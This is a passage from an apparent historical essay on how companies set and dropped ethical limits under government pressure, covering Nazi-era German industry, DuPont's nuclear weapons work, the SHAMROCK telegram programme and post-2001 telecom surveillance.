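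The government continued to threaten firms between the seizures. In September 1937 Hitler announced that the state would take full control of business if private firms did not carry out his four-year economic plan. In October 1938 Göring demanded an extra billion marks of export earnings and threatened to appoint a commissioner with the power to seize whole sectors. One of the industrialists who met to discuss this, probably Ernst Poensgen of the steel group Vereinigte Stahlwerke, recorded that business "never has been in such danger as today". The government appointed a commissioner for coal in 1939, with authority over output and distribution.

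Hayes argues that executives usually worried less about losing their companies than about losing ground to more cooperative competitors. The chemical combine IG Farben was reluctant to expand its output of synthetic fibres as fast as the regime wanted, so the authorities had five regional firms set up, largely with public money, to make up the difference and compete with it. The government could then get the fibres without compelling Farben, and Farben learned that it would lose part of its market if it refused. In 1940 Farben executives recommended joining a government aluminium scheme in Norway because they expected Göring's company to take the opportunity if they did not.

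The same fear affected much worse decisions. Hayes thinks IG Farben would not have agreed to put a synthetic rubber factory at Auschwitz unless its leaders had believed that refusing would endanger their monopoly. That helps explain the decision but does little to excuse it, because a monopoly is a commercial advantage and Farben had survived competition in fibres.

Buchheim and Scherner had considered the threats and discounted them. Buchheim argued that executives never took talk of nationalisation seriously, because it would have done the regime more harm than good. Scherner noted that the government very rarely used such methods against business after 1936 or 1937. Hayes replies that by 1938 it hardly needed to, because firms had learned from the examples. He compares the argument to saying that nobody had reason to fear nuclear weapons during the Cold War, since no one had used them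 after Nagasaki. Buchheim and Scherner's reply and Hayes's rejoinder appeared in the same issue of the German Historical Institute's *Bulletin 45 (Fall 2009)*. Tim Schanetzky, in *Big Steel and World War II*, still calls the extent of firms' freedom controversial, although he notes that various recent studies have found less coercion than historians often assumed.

The lack of seizures after 1937 does not show whether firms were free or frightened, since we would expect it in either case. Cases in which a firm held back are more informative. IG Farben held back over fibres, and it kept its property but gained five competitors. This suggests that a large company could sometimes refuse a project, at least in peacetime, if it was prepared to lose business. Buchheim and Scherner are therefore right that firms often had a choice, and Hayes is right that the government could make refusal very expensive.

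### Opel and the bomber parts

Opel, a German car maker, belonged to General Motors. Hayes takes Opel's story from a book by the historian Henry Turner. In mid-1936 Opel's managers reported to General Motors that they faced "a veiled threat of confiscation". In the autumn of 1939, after the war began, the American managers withdrew from Opel's board and agreed that the company would make components for German bombers. According to Turner, they agreed only to prevent Junkers, by then a state firm, from carrying out a takeover that the government had authorised.

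General Motors had little to gain by refusing to make parts for the Luftwaffe. It would have lost its German subsidiary, and Junkers would have taken over the factory and could have made the same parts there, perhaps after some delay. Refusing would have kept General Motors out of the work but done little to reduce the supply of bombers.

Unlike William Arthur Albright in 1915, the Americans who left the board had approved the work. If General Motors had a limit on arming Germany, it dropped the limit itself under threat, and the state did not have to override it. Buchheim and Scherner could call this a commercial decision to protect a valuable asset. Hayes could answer that the asset needed protection only because the government had threatened it. Opel's foreign owners may also have been easier to pressure than German ones, so the case is an uncertain guide to what a company such as Krupp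 could have refused.

### Junkers as a warning to others

After the war, Milch testified at the trial of IG Farben's managers, where a defence lawyer asked him what a business could expect if it turned down the state's orders. According to the record of the Nuernberg Military Tribunal, Milch answered that Junkers had refused a government request in 1933 or 1934, and that the state had then taken over Junkers's plant and paid him for it. Asked about a wartime businessman who refused to employ the foreign workers and prisoners of war allocated to him, Milch said the man would have gone before the People's Court, which would normally have sentenced him to death.

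The answers were useful to the defendants, who wanted to show that they had acted out of necessity. Milch did not mention that he had organised the seizure himself, and he made it sound simpler than it was. Junkers had offered to cooperate and signed over his patents, but the ministry took his company anyway. Most of the money went to Junkers's widow.

The letters and memoranda that Hayes quotes are better evidence of what executives feared in the 1930s than testimony given after the war, because they date from that time and their writers had no court to persuade. Hayes puts Junkers first among the seizures that intimidated business, but the executives he quotes cite Göring's works when they give an example. The effect of the Junkers seizure on industry in general is therefore uncertain.

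Aircraft makers had more reason to take notice. On 20 October 1933, two days after Junkers gave up his majority, Milch called the heads of the aircraft and engine companies to Berlin, told them about the rearmament programme, and appealed to their loyalty and patriotism. They had probably heard what had happened in Dessau, and it would have been a warning like the one Huddleston saw in the Pentagon's threats to punish Anthropic outside its contract in 2026. But cooperation did not make the aircraft makers safe either. Ernst Heinkel's firm had worked closely with the military since the 1920s, and the regime removed him from the firm's management too, during the war.

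## DuPont and nuclear weapons, 1934 to 1950

In autumn 1942, the US government asked the chemical company DuPont to make plutonium for an atomic bomb. DuPont had made explosives for well over a century, but its directors were reluctant, partly because its work in the First World War had damaged its reputation. The US government did not arrest them or threaten to take their shares, as the Nazi government had done to Hugo Junkers. They accepted on terms meant to show that the company was not profiting from the war and would not stay in the business of making bombs.

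### "Merchants of death"

DuPont began in 1802 as a gunpowder maker in Delaware. During the First World War it produced 1.5 billion pounds of powder, 40 per cent of what the Allies used, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project Spotlight*. Many Americans later resented the large profits DuPont made from the war.

In 1934 the Senate set up a committee on the munitions industry, known as the Nye Committee after its chairman, Gerald Nye. It spent two years documenting the profits of chemical and munitions firms. *Making the Invisible Engineer Visible* (Johnston, 2011) explains that the committee's work led many people to conclude that business interests had engineered America's entry into the First World War. *Savannah River Site Cold War Historic Property Documentation* (Gillett, Reed and colleagues, 2007) says that Alger Hiss, a lawyer, called DuPont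 "merchants of death" during the investigation.

In a 1965 interview, Walter Carpenter, DuPont's president during the Second World War, dismissed the accusation as silly, arguing that nothing disrupts industry more than a war (*Walter S. Carpenter's Interview*, National Museum of Nuclear Science & History). He was right that profiting from a war does not prove that a firm caused it. But his argument that war is bad for business was weak for a company that had sold so much gunpowder.

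The criticism made DuPont wary of looking like a profiteer, but the company continued its war work. By 1942 it was building and running several very large government plants, and much of the output of its ordinary factories also went to the government. It still had an explosives department. Its reluctance over the bomb therefore did not come from a general refusal to make munitions. DuPont set its limits on nuclear work during its negotiations with the army.

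### General Groves's request

In September 1942, army engineer Leslie Groves took charge of the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb. One route to a bomb used plutonium, an artificial element. Scientists at the University of Chicago planned to make it by exposing uranium to neutrons in a reactor and then separating the plutonium chemically. Groves wanted a large industrial company to turn their plans into a factory.

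The army had already begun to involve DuPont in stages. The *1943 Memorandum for the Construction of Hanford*, drawn up for the government, DuPont and the university to sign, describes them. In August and September, DuPont lent engineers to Chicago, knowing only that the work had great military importance. In October, it agreed to help design a small separation plant, still not knowing how the scientists would make the material or what it was for. In November, its staff spent three days reviewing the project and reported "obvious grave difficulties but no apparent fatal obstacles".

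The government then asked DuPont to produce plutonium on a large scale. DuPont suggested that officials first compare plutonium with two other ways of getting material for a bomb. The government borrowed three DuPont employees for a committee of five, which made the comparison in six days. After the committee reported in December, the government asked again. DuPont repeated that it was reluctant, but the government insisted, and the company signed a preliminary contract on 21 December.

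DuPont had good technical reasons to hesitate. Its expertise was in chemistry, and no industrial company in the country had worked with nuclear physics. Carpenter said the job had looked "about equivalent to perpetual motion". By September 1943 scientists had made about four millionths of a pound of plutonium, and DuPont was designing a plant to produce roughly a pound a day.

The company also feared a disaster. According to the memorandum, if the cooling water stopped for a few seconds and the safety devices failed, water in the reactor would start to boil within three seconds. The uranium could then catch fire and release radioactive smoke that would kill or injure people until the air had diluted it. Carpenter recalled telling the board that the results might be catastrophic. He thought that without government protection, an accident could have wiped out the company.

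The third worry was the company's reputation. Carpenter believed DuPont could be accused of profiteering after this war, fairly or not, as it had been after the last one.

None of these was an objection to making an atomic bomb. In the memorandum, DuPont expressed no opinion on whether plutonium would work as a weapon, and the government took full responsibility for the material on delivery. DuPont's agreement also stated in writing that the danger was the government's responsibility, which Brunner Mond's managers at Silvertown seem only to have assumed.

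DuPont also had an interest in leaving a record of its reluctance. The memorandum attributes the company's "extreme reluctance" to inexperience and does not mention its reputation. DuPont's executives later sent Groves corrections to a draft history of the project and insisted that it show they had not sought the work for profit. Still, the reluctance was probably real, because DuPont had proposed a comparison that might have led the government to choose another process. Not everyone at the company shared it. Crawford Greenewalt, the chemical engineer who became its link with the Chicago scientists, watched the first controlled chain reaction there on 2 December and called it "a thrilling experience".

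Groves told the company that President Roosevelt and his advisers wanted the project to go ahead and that the Germans might be working on the same thing. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Corporate Partners* (2014) credits a telephone call from Roosevelt with persuading DuPont's president, Carpenter. Carpenter himself mentioned only Groves passing on Roosevelt's wishes. Speaking more than twenty years later, he admitted to a poor memory, but he would probably have remembered a call from Roosevelt.

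DuPont's executive committee of about nine men made the decision, and the thirty-member board approved it without going into much detail. Carpenter said the company had "really no alternative", but he was describing a duty and mentioned no threat. He found it "unthinkable" that an American company with DuPont's history would refuse. The government had a strong case, because if Germany had built the bomb first, the Allies would have had no defence except a bomb of their own.

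### A dollar and a way out

The government agreed to pay all of DuPont's costs plus a one-dollar fee. It would own any patents and cover any losses, including those from an accident. DuPont could keep paying its staff company salaries, which were 1.5 to 2.5 times what the government or universities paid for similar work. It could also leave nine months after the war ended. According to *DuPont Joins the Team*, a short history of this stage of the Manhattan Project, the company vowed to stay out of the bomb business after the war.

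DuPont made a real sacrifice by accepting a one-dollar fee. TIME put the cost of the Hanford plutonium plant in Washington State at $350 million, so a fee of, for example, 3 per cent would have come to $10.5 million. But Carpenter admitted that the offer was "not entirely unselfish", because it protected DuPont from the charge of profiteering.

Taking no profit also helped DuPont ask for protection against losses. According to the memorandum, a company working only for the national war effort could not justly be made to risk its own resources. DuPont would probably have demanded this protection whatever the fee, because the possible losses were so large, but taking no profit let it do so with a better conscience.

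DuPont's limit on profit was much more binding than its limit on taking part. The contract fixed the fee, so DuPont could not collect more unless the government agreed. The exit clause allowed DuPont to leave but did not require it to. The company's vow to stay out of the bomb business was only a statement of intent, and the government, which had received it, was also the customer most likely to want DuPont back.

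### Leaving Hanford

DuPont's first reactor at Hanford started up in September 1944, and the site made the plutonium for the bomb dropped on Nagasaki. The company handed Hanford over to General Electric in 1946. AIP's catalogue entry for the company's papers, *E. I. du Pont de Nemours & Company Atomic Energy Division records*, dates the handover to 1948, but Johnston and Gillett et al. both give 1946, which also fits the exit clause.

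DuPont kept its promise to leave atomic energy in 1946, but it gave up little by leaving and would have had good reasons to do so even without the promise. Johnston reports that in July 1944 Greenewalt listed the arguments for and against staying. He foresaw no commercial uses except perhaps luminous or sterilising paints, and he thought the chance of recovering the money "very remote". Physicists would be hard to recruit, and nylon and other synthetic materials promised better profits. The Hanford reactors were also wearing out, because radiation was distorting the graphite inside them.

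DuPont's departure did not stop plutonium production. Carpenter recalled that General Electric was "very anxious" to take over, so the government had a substitute ready.

DuPont returned to weapons work with a smaller job. In late 1948 the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had taken over the nuclear programme, asked it to review the chemical processes used in making plutonium. DuPont, with Greenewalt now its president, accepted. The review involved no reactors and suited a chemical company well, but it came within three years of DuPont's leaving Hanford and before the Soviet Union had tested a bomb.

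### The hydrogen bomb plant

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and on 31 January 1950 President Truman decided to go ahead with work on the hydrogen bomb. *Atomic Shield*, an official history of the Atomic Energy Commission, gives both dates (Hewlett and Duncan, 1972). The new bomb needed tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that reactors can make, and the commission wanted another plant to produce it.

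Officials visited Greenewalt in May 1950 and formally asked DuPont in June to design, build and run the plant. According to Gillett and colleagues, the company wanted full responsibility for designing and building the reactors, and time to study the early plans. Greenewalt's last condition was that Truman himself ask for DuPont's help, because of the project's urgency and its importance to national security. Truman sent a short letter on 25 July, and DuPont's executive committee accepted the next day.

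Other accounts date Truman's request differently. AIP puts it in the summer of 1949, months before he decided to pursue the hydrogen bomb. The Department of Energy's *Letter to DuPont and Decision to Build Plant* puts it on 28 November 1950, but Greenewalt had told the company's shareholders about the project in October. The government publicly announced the site, on the Savannah River in South Carolina, that November, and the later date probably comes from that announcement.

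The correct date matters because it places DuPont's acceptance a month after the Korean War began on 25 June 1950. The commission had first approached the company in peacetime, when the pressure came from rivalry with the Soviet Union. The war may have made refusal harder, but DuPont's recorded conditions were about information, the president's signature and control of the project, and it could have asked for all of them in peacetime.

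DuPont again took its costs plus a dollar, this time a dollar a year, gave up the patents and obtained protection from lawsuits. TIME reported that it had only just received its dollar for Hanford because the government had taken so long to close the contract. Greenewalt told shareholders that the company had not wanted the new job and had accepted only after top officials assured it that the project was vital. DuPont feared being called a merchant of death again. It was also fighting three antitrust suits aimed at breaking it up, and did not want to give the government's lawyers anything more to use against it. The columnist Arthur Krock complained that the government was trying to make DuPont bigger and smaller at the same time.

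Gillett and colleagues write that no other American firm could match DuPont's experience of designing and building such plants. The government therefore had good reason to ask DuPont, and DuPont had good reason to think that its refusal would matter. But by then General Electric had run the Hanford reactors for four years, so a refusal would probably have delayed the new plant rather than prevented it.

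The original plan called for two reactors, but by 1955 DuPont was running five at Savannah River. From about 1967 to 1980, after most of the Hanford reactors had closed, the site was the country's main source of weapons-grade plutonium. In October 1987 DuPont announced that it would not renew its contract. It said that the government no longer seemed willing to guarantee the work and that other companies could now do it, reasons unrelated to its wartime vow. DuPont left on 31 March 1989, nearly 39 years after accepting the job.

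### Giving up the profit instead of the work

DuPont kept its limit on profit at both plants, for more than forty years in all. It chose to break its promise to stay out of the bomb business after requests, but no order, from the government. Its return to that business is a clearer case of erosion than its work in 1942, when it was reluctant but had made no earlier promise. It returned first as an adviser in 1948 and then as the builder and operator of a weapons plant in 1950.

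The limit on profit was easier to keep because working for a dollar saved the government money, whereas refusing to work would have deprived it of plutonium. Truman's letter was an equally easy condition to meet, since it took him only a few minutes, and it gave DuPont something to show its critics.

Giving up the profit was a reasonable response for a company worried about its reputation. The critics of the 1930s had accused munitions makers of wanting war because it paid, and they could not say that of a firm earning a dollar a year. But forgoing profit does not address the objection that making hydrogen bombs is wrong. DuPont kept doing the work, whereas William Arthur Albright had given up both his post and his dividend.

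The one-dollar fee may even have made it easier for DuPont to take part. It let the directors accept the work without looking like profiteers, and because the government promised to cover costs and losses, the company could continue the work for decades without losing money. In 1942 the directors would probably have agreed anyway, since Carpenter found refusal unthinkable. In 1950, with the world war over and the government suing to break up the company, a contract with an ordinary profit would have been much harder to defend to the public, and Greenewalt might well have turned it down.

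## American telecom firms and secret requests for customer data

By 1950 three American telegraph companies had obtained secret assurances from the Truman administration, whereas DuPont could show its critics the letter that Truman gave it that year. The telegraph companies had been letting the government copy their customers' international telegrams since 1945, and two of them continued until 1975. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the government secretly asked telephone companies for similar help.

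### How much of the limit was law

The ethical limit here was a carrier's duty to keep its customers' messages private, and in 1945 most of that duty was law. Section 605 of the Communications Act of 1934 forbade anyone handling a telegram to reveal its contents or existence to outsiders. The exceptions included a subpoena and a "demand of other lawful authority". According to the House Committee on Government Operations' report *Interception of International Telecommunications by the National Security Agency* (about 1977), no court had interpreted the second exception to mean anything other than some form of official process.

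Military lawyers said the copying was lawful, and the companies could not ask a court to confirm this without revealing the copying. The law still let the companies choose, as a matter of policy, whether to accept an official's word or insist on a subpoena.

By 2001, Federal Communications Commission rules barred carriers from releasing customer information without authority, as Fox News' *Ex-Qwest CEO Balked at NSA's Request for Records* noted. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978 had set up a secret court to approve surveillance of foreign agents in the United States. Another statute let a carrier help the government without a court order if the Attorney General certified in writing that the law required none, and protected the carrier from lawsuits if it relied on the certificate. But the government claimed that the president could authorise the surveillance himself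 under the Constitution. Whether a carrier that insisted on a court order was doing more than the law required or only obeying it depended on whether that claim was correct.

### The army's visit to New York

During the Second World War, military censors could lawfully read every international telegram. On 18 August 1945, four days after Japan surrendered, the army sent two men to New York to ask the telegraph companies to keep supplying foreign governments' messages in peacetime. Senator Frank Church's committee, which investigated the intelligence agencies in 1975 and 1976, reconstructed the visit from army papers in *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans*.

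An official at ITT "very definitely and finally refused". A vice president of Western Union agreed to help unless the Attorney General ruled the copying illegal. On 21 August the army's men went back to ITT and told a vice president that his company would not want to be the only one that failed to cooperate. The vice president went to ITT's president that day, and the president agreed on the same condition as Western Union. The army's men also met RCA's president on the 21st, and he was willing but wanted to hear from the Attorney General first.

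L. Britt Snider, the committee lawyer who investigated the programme, remembered this a little differently. He wrote in *Unlucky SHAMROCK*, more than twenty years later, that ITT gave way after learning that the presidents of both RCA and Western Union had agreed. In the committee's account, only a vice president had consented for Western Union, and it is unclear whether the army's men had yet seen RCA's president. The army's men may have made ITT feel more isolated than it was. ITT's managers were like a supplier who sells because he expects all his competitors to.

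The companies consulted their lawyers during these few days, who all advised against taking part. According to the army's men, the executives feared that favourable opinions from the chief lawyers of the army and navy might not protect them in a civil court. They also feared that the telegraph workers' union, which had often reported small breaches of the communications rules, might find out about this larger one. The executives were prepared to ignore their lawyers if the Attorney General would protect them.

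ITT and Western Union began supplying telegrams by 1 September and RCA by 9 October. In its summary, the committee infers from this that the Attorney General, Tom Clark, had given the companies the assurance of protection they had asked for, but it admits in its detailed account that no document shows he did. According to an army letter from March 1946, RCA and Western Union had "placed themselves in precarious positions" because nobody had established that the operation was legal. The companies probably started without the assurance.

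### Promises from two Defense Secretaries

By 1947 the companies wanted assurances from President Truman as well. On 16 December Defense Secretary James Forrestal, saying he spoke for Truman, told ITT and RCA that their help was essential and that they would not face prosecution. He warned them he could not bind his successors. Western Union was not at the meeting, but its president heard about it in January.

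In June 1948, Forrestal's office asked Congress to amend section 605 so that agencies chosen by the president could obtain foreign governments' messages. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the amendment in a closed session, but not unanimously. Forrestal's representative told the chairman that he did not want "an airing of the whole matter on the Floor". The amendment went no further, but a Defense official thought the attempt had given the administration what it needed to keep the companies cooperating.

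The government had a reason to avoid an open debate, since foreign embassies would have stopped sending useful telegrams through American companies if they had read about the arrangement in the newspapers. But secrecy left the companies with a promise that the government would not enforce the law, which protected them less than a change in the law would have. A memorandum of November 1948 discussed RCA's possible liabilities for handing over messages, so someone at or near the company understood this. In 1949 the companies asked the next Defense Secretary, Louis Johnson, to renew the assurances, and he told them that the president and the Attorney General approved. The Church Committee found no sign that the companies asked again.

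### Thirty years of copying

Under the operation, codenamed SHAMROCK, the army received more than it had first requested. Sidney Sparks, the RCA executive who arranged the details, rejected a plan for his employees to pick out foreign governments' telegrams, because he did not want the employees involved. He testified that special connections on particular lines would have been no better, since "everybody and his brother" would have known what the company was doing. To keep the operation secret from its staff, RCA gave the army the tapes of all its international messages, on the understanding that the army would select only the foreign traffic.

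ITT also gave access to everything, so two of the three companies had dropped their limit on sharing customers' messages. Western Union kept a narrower limit. It supplied only the telegrams of certain foreign targets and all the traffic to one country, and it insisted that its own employees operate the microfilm camera and handle the messages.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, took over the SHAMROCK programme when Truman created the agency in 1952. For the first decade its staff sorted the telegrams by hand, and there were too many to select by content. Then the companies began storing telegrams on magnetic tape. By 1964 the NSA could search RCA's tapes by computer, and ITT was changing over by 1965. The agency had begun keeping a "watch list" of American citizens, which later included civil rights and antiwar activists, and it could now pick out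 their telegrams. In the programme's last two or three years, NSA analysts reviewed about 150,000 telegrams a month. The Church Committee called SHAMROCK probably the largest government interception programme ever to affect Americans.

The companies told the committee that they had assumed the NSA wanted only foreign messages. None could find a record of any agreement, and no witness could remember executives reviewing the arrangement. Only a few people in each company knew of it. The companies said they had acted out of patriotism and had received no money or favours. Louis Tordella, the NSA's former deputy director, also insisted to Snider that the companies did not know the NSA was reading Americans' telegrams.

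The committee accepted that the NSA had never told the companies what it did with the tapes, but the companies had handed them over without ever asking. If they had asked, the NSA might have refused to answer. A supplier that restricts how its customer uses a product, as Anthropic restricts domestic surveillance, needs to be able to find out how the customer uses it.

Managers at Western Union International, which took over Western Union's overseas business in 1963, eventually questioned the arrangement. One executive recalled finding the microfilm machine in about 1965 and demanding that the NSA put its request in writing. He said the NSA took the machine away instead. According to the agency's papers, however, a different vice president found the machine in February 1968, and a courier could not say what the arrangement was based on. The papers do not show when the machine was removed.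 Other copying continued until 1972, when company officials discovered it and stopped it. In both accounts, managers who had made no promises to the army in 1945 found the arrangement hard to justify. The committee's report gives no indication that the government punished the company for ending it.

### How Congress found out

In May 1975 Church's staff received an internal CIA list of the agency's past abuses. It mentioned a New York office that the CIA had provided for the NSA to copy telegrams. The CIA had stopped providing it in 1973 because its general counsel was worried about operating inside the country. Defense Secretary James Schlesinger ended SHAMROCK on 15 May 1975. The NSA told the committee that the programme was no longer producing much of value and that the risk of exposure had grown, though the official who first briefed Snider gave him only the first reason.

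After newspapers printed parts of the story that summer, the NSA began to explain itself. Snider recommended keeping the companies' names secret, arguing that they had acted patriotically and that exposure would discourage others from helping. The committee's chief counsel, Frederick Schwarz, replied that the companies had owed their customers privacy. The committee sided with Schwarz, despite a personal appeal from the Attorney General, and Church read out the names on 6 November 1975. Snider recalled a largely party-line vote, but at that day's hearing Senator Barry Goldwater said he was one of only three members to vote against release, and Richard Schweiker, a Republican, said he had voted for it.

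In his statement that day, Church dated the programme to 1947 and said that nobody had ever introduced the promised legislation. The papers on the army's visits in 1945 and the amendment of 1948 came to light the following spring. Snider found the timing suspicious and wondered why officials were still searching months after his investigation had closed. But according to the House report, an inquiry by staff of Bella Abzug's House subcommittee led to the discovery of some of the papers in the National Archives, and the Defense Department then let the Church Committee see them but not the House. Snider also thought the papers cast doubt on the companies' claim to have no records, since the matter had occupied their top executives for at least four years.

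Abzug's staff had gone directly to the companies. RCA and ITT offered to testify, then withdrew their offers under government pressure and demanded subpoenas. In February 1976 President Ford asked Western Union International to withhold documents, citing executive privilege, which normally protects the president's own branch. The company gave Abzug's subcommittee an old list of NSA targets anyway. Snider remembered watching Abzug berate the executives several weeks after the Church Committee released its final report, but the House report dates their testimony to March, before that release. He also recalled that customers soon sued the companies over SHAMROCK.

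### The carriers after September 2001

On 4 October 2001 President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to collect certain international calls and emails without court orders, along with records of who had contacted whom. The *NSA IG Report*, a March 2009 draft by the NSA's Office of the Inspector General, gives the fullest account of the companies' role but identifies them only by letter.

Companies A and B offered their help before the president had signed any authorisation. Company B had noticed odd patterns in domestic calling records around 11 September and offered the records to the NSA, which had no authority to take them and suggested contacting the FBI. From 8 October, NSA staff approached A, B and C separately and told them that taking part was voluntary. All three agreed within days, and together they gave the agency access to about 81 per cent of international calls into and out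 of the country. Officially, none of them knew that the others had agreed. They agreed without the kind of pressure the army had put on ITT in 1945, when it played on the company's fear of being the only one to refuse.

Documents leaked in the 2010s made it easier to name the firms involved. In 2015 ProPublica and The New York Times identified AT&T as the NSA's partner in a programme called Fairview. According to WGBH's summary of their findings, *AT&T Had Long, 'Highly Collaborative' Partnership With NSA* (2015), AT&T had put surveillance equipment in at least 17 of its internet hubs and was praised in one document for its "extreme willingness to help". Scientific American's *NSA Spying Relies on AT&T's "Extreme Willingness to Help"* reports that a second programme included Verizon and MCI, a long-distance carrier that Verizon bought in 2006.

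It is less certain which companies handed over records of domestic calls. USA Today reported in May 2006 that AT&T, Verizon and BellSouth had done so and that Qwest had refused. AT&T said it had an obligation to assist government agencies, according to Michigan Public's *Phone Companies Distance Themselves from NSA* (2006). BellSouth and Verizon denied the story. Svensson, of the Associated Press, pointed out that the denials came from companies that had mainly been local carriers, which left long-distance carriers such as AT&T and MCI as possible sources. Verizon would not say whether its denial covered MCI, according to RCR Wireless News' *Verizon denies working with NSA*. The inspector general's draft fits this reading. It says that the NSA did not approach local carriers and that A and B supplied records from their long-distance and international networks. AT&T and MCI are therefore more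 likely sources than BellSouth.

### Letters instead of court orders

The NSA sent the companies 147 letters between October 2001 and December 2006, usually one each time the president renewed the programme. The letters said that he had authorised the companies' help, and most added that the Attorney General considered it lawful. These assurances were better than those the telegraph companies had received, because they were in writing and members of Congress could later read them. But the letters did not include the government's legal reasoning. Even the NSA's general counsel and inspector general had not read the full Justice Department opinion that served as the programme's legal basis.

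Some company lawyers wanted more legal assurance. In June 2003 Company C, citing its liability, asked the Attorney General for a written opinion and a direct instruction to comply. He sent a letter asserting that the request was lawful and ordering the company to follow it. Company F, an internet provider, also asked for a letter from the Attorney General. Its chief executive reportedly agreed to help, but the company did not take part because of liability concerns. When Company G wanted to consult outside lawyers, the NSA dropped the request because it considered telling more people riskier than doing without the company's help.

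In March 2004 Justice Department lawyers concluded that the programme's bulk collection of internet records was illegal. That month's letters cited the approval of the president's own counsel instead of the Attorney General's. The president ended the collection within days, though the secret court allowed it again in July. Companies A, B and C continued to supply calls until January 2007.

On 24 January 2006, a month after The New York Times exposed the programme, companies A, B and C received the formal certification, described in the statute, that the law required no warrant or court order. For more than four years, they had relied mostly on letters from the NSA's director, although Congress had provided for a stronger document. They may have trusted the government, or felt that asking for more during an emergency would look obstructive.

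### Qwest and Joseph Nacchio

Qwest, a carrier based in Denver, refused the NSA's request for customer records. According to a statement by his lawyer, reported by CBS News, chief executive Joseph Nacchio asked whether the agency had legal authority for the request and learned that it had none and did not want to use any legal process, including the secret court. He concluded that handing over the records would break the privacy rules of the Telecommunications Act. USA Today reported that the agency told Qwest that refusing could endanger national security. The lawyer said the requests continued until Nacchio left in June 2002, and Qwest reportedly kept refusing under his successor.

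Other evidence makes Qwest's refusal look less complete. In the inspector general's draft, the chief executive of Company E agreed on 11 February 2002 to provide call records for the security of the Winter Olympics in Salt Lake City, but after long discussions its general counsel declined. *Olympic Fact-Checking of the NSA*, a post on the surveillance blog Emptywheel, presumes that Company E was Qwest. If so, the draft contradicts Nacchio's lawyer and credits the refusal to Qwest's general counsel instead of Nacchio. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2013 that Qwest had also helped the FBI and the NSA monitor the content of emails and texts around Salt Lake City for up to six months. These accounts disagree about dates and about what Qwest supplied, so they do not prove that it gave in. Qwest probably did refuse to supply call records routinely, but it may not have refused everything the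 government asked for.

In court papers released in 2007, Nacchio also claimed that the government had retaliated against Qwest for refusing an NSA request by denying it a contract called Groundbreaker, and perhaps others. He said the NSA made the request, which he considered improper, on 27 February 2001, more than six months before the 11 September attacks. He was meeting the agency that day to discuss Groundbreaker, which was to modernise its computer systems. The trial judge would not let him put these claims to the jury, according to ABC News' *Ex-Qwest CEO* (2007).

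Nacchio made the claim while appealing his conviction for insider trading. Prosecutors said he had sold $52 million of stock when he knew the company was in trouble, and he answered that he had expected large government contracts. Saying that the contracts were lost to retaliation helped his defence, as ABA Journal's *US Had Spy Program Before Sept. 11, Ex-CEO Says* shows. The SEC, the US securities regulator, separately accused him of directing a fraud involving about $3 billion of reported revenue.

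None of this proves he invented the meeting or the refusal, and the government's secrecy kept him from testing his claim in court. But the inspector general's draft describes no such request before September 2001 and says the NSA treated participation in the later programme as voluntary. A company can also lose a contract for ordinary reasons. The refusal is credible because several accounts support it, but the evidence for retaliation is mainly his own word, which he badly needed a jury or an appeal court to believe.

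### Immunity after the event

After the newspaper stories of 2005 and 2006, customers sued AT&T, Verizon and other carriers. The companies could not disclose the letters that might have helped their defense. The Bush administration asked Congress to protect the companies.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 Amendments Act of 2007* (2007) accompanied a bill to protect telecom firms from lawsuits over their alleged help with warrantless surveillance. Committee members had read the government's letters to the firms. In a passage reproduced in the court papers of *Google Inc. et al v. Egger et al*, the committee reported that every letter cited the president's authorisation and all but one cited the Attorney General's finding that the work was lawful. The exception covered a period of less than sixty days.

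The final law, the FISA Amendments Act, took effect on 10 July 2008. It required courts to dismiss a suit if the Attorney General certified that the carrier had acted on such a written request as part of a presidential counterterrorism programme between September 2001 and January 2007. The request had to state that the activity had been determined to be lawful, but the Attorney General did not have to be the one who determined it, so the letters of March 2004 also qualified. A judge could review the certificate but not decide whether the surveillance itself was legal. A federal court dismissed the main suits in 2009, and an appeal court upheld the immunity in 2011.

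Supporters of immunity had a fair argument. The carriers had answered a government request after the September 11 attacks, with written assurances from senior officials, and could not check the classified facts. If customers could bankrupt them with lawsuits, the next company might refuse to give lawful, urgent help. Tordella had worried about the same thing in 1975. But a carrier already had protection if it waited for the proper certificate or a court order. The new law protected companies that had accepted weaker assurances, and it left customers unable to hold anyone in the industry responsible.

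The assurances of the 1940s depended on the administration that gave them, and the telegraph companies faced the lawsuits themselves. In 2008 Congress honoured another administration's assurances by retroactively cancelling lawsuits against the carriers. This made it harder for any carrier that wanted to protect its customers to bind itself to doing so. Directors cannot cancel the penalty of a lawsuit themselves, but the next carrier's lawyers would know that Congress could and had. Qwest had avoided the legal risk by being cautious, and Congress had now removed that risk for the other carriers.

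### What a refusal could change

Secrecy also removed the commercial reason for refusing. Customers cannot reward a carrier for protecting their messages if they do not know that anyone has asked for them. Privacy groups praised Qwest only when the story leaked in 2006, four years after Nacchio had left. Until then, AT&T had little to fear from its customers.

The argument that another firm will supply what one refuses to is weaker for private messages than for phosphorus or bomber parts. No other carrier could hand over Qwest's records of its customers' calls. Similarly, Western Union insisted on handling its own traffic, which kept most of its American customers' telegrams from the NSA regardless of what RCA and ITT did.

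A single refusal still did little to stop the surveillance as a whole. The NSA had access to 81 per cent of international calls, so it could leave F and G alone. It could not have done the same with A or B, because its director, Keith Alexander, thought that losing those partnerships would irrevocably damage American signals intelligence. A and B, the two companies that had volunteered, had the most power to change the programme by refusing.

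After the programme became public in December 2005, one carrier told the NSA that it would prefer to supply call records under a court order rather than on the president's authority alone. The Justice Department and the NSA went to the secret court, which signed the first order on 24 May 2006. The order gave the NSA essentially the same bulk access to call records as before, but the carrier had much less to fear from a lawsuit because it was now compelled to supply them.

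## American chemical firms from Vietnam to 1990

AT&T's customers did not learn for more than four years what the company was giving the NSA, but weapons are harder to hide. Protesters were marching against Dow Chemical about a year after the Air Force first asked it to make napalm, and Dow still declined to set any limit on the work. In the following decades, Monsanto set limits on its sales of a group of polluting chemicals, and Mobay and Occidental set limits on their sales of a nerve gas ingredient. The government used the Defense Production Act (DPA) against Monsanto but only threatened to use it against the other two.

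### Dow's case for making napalm

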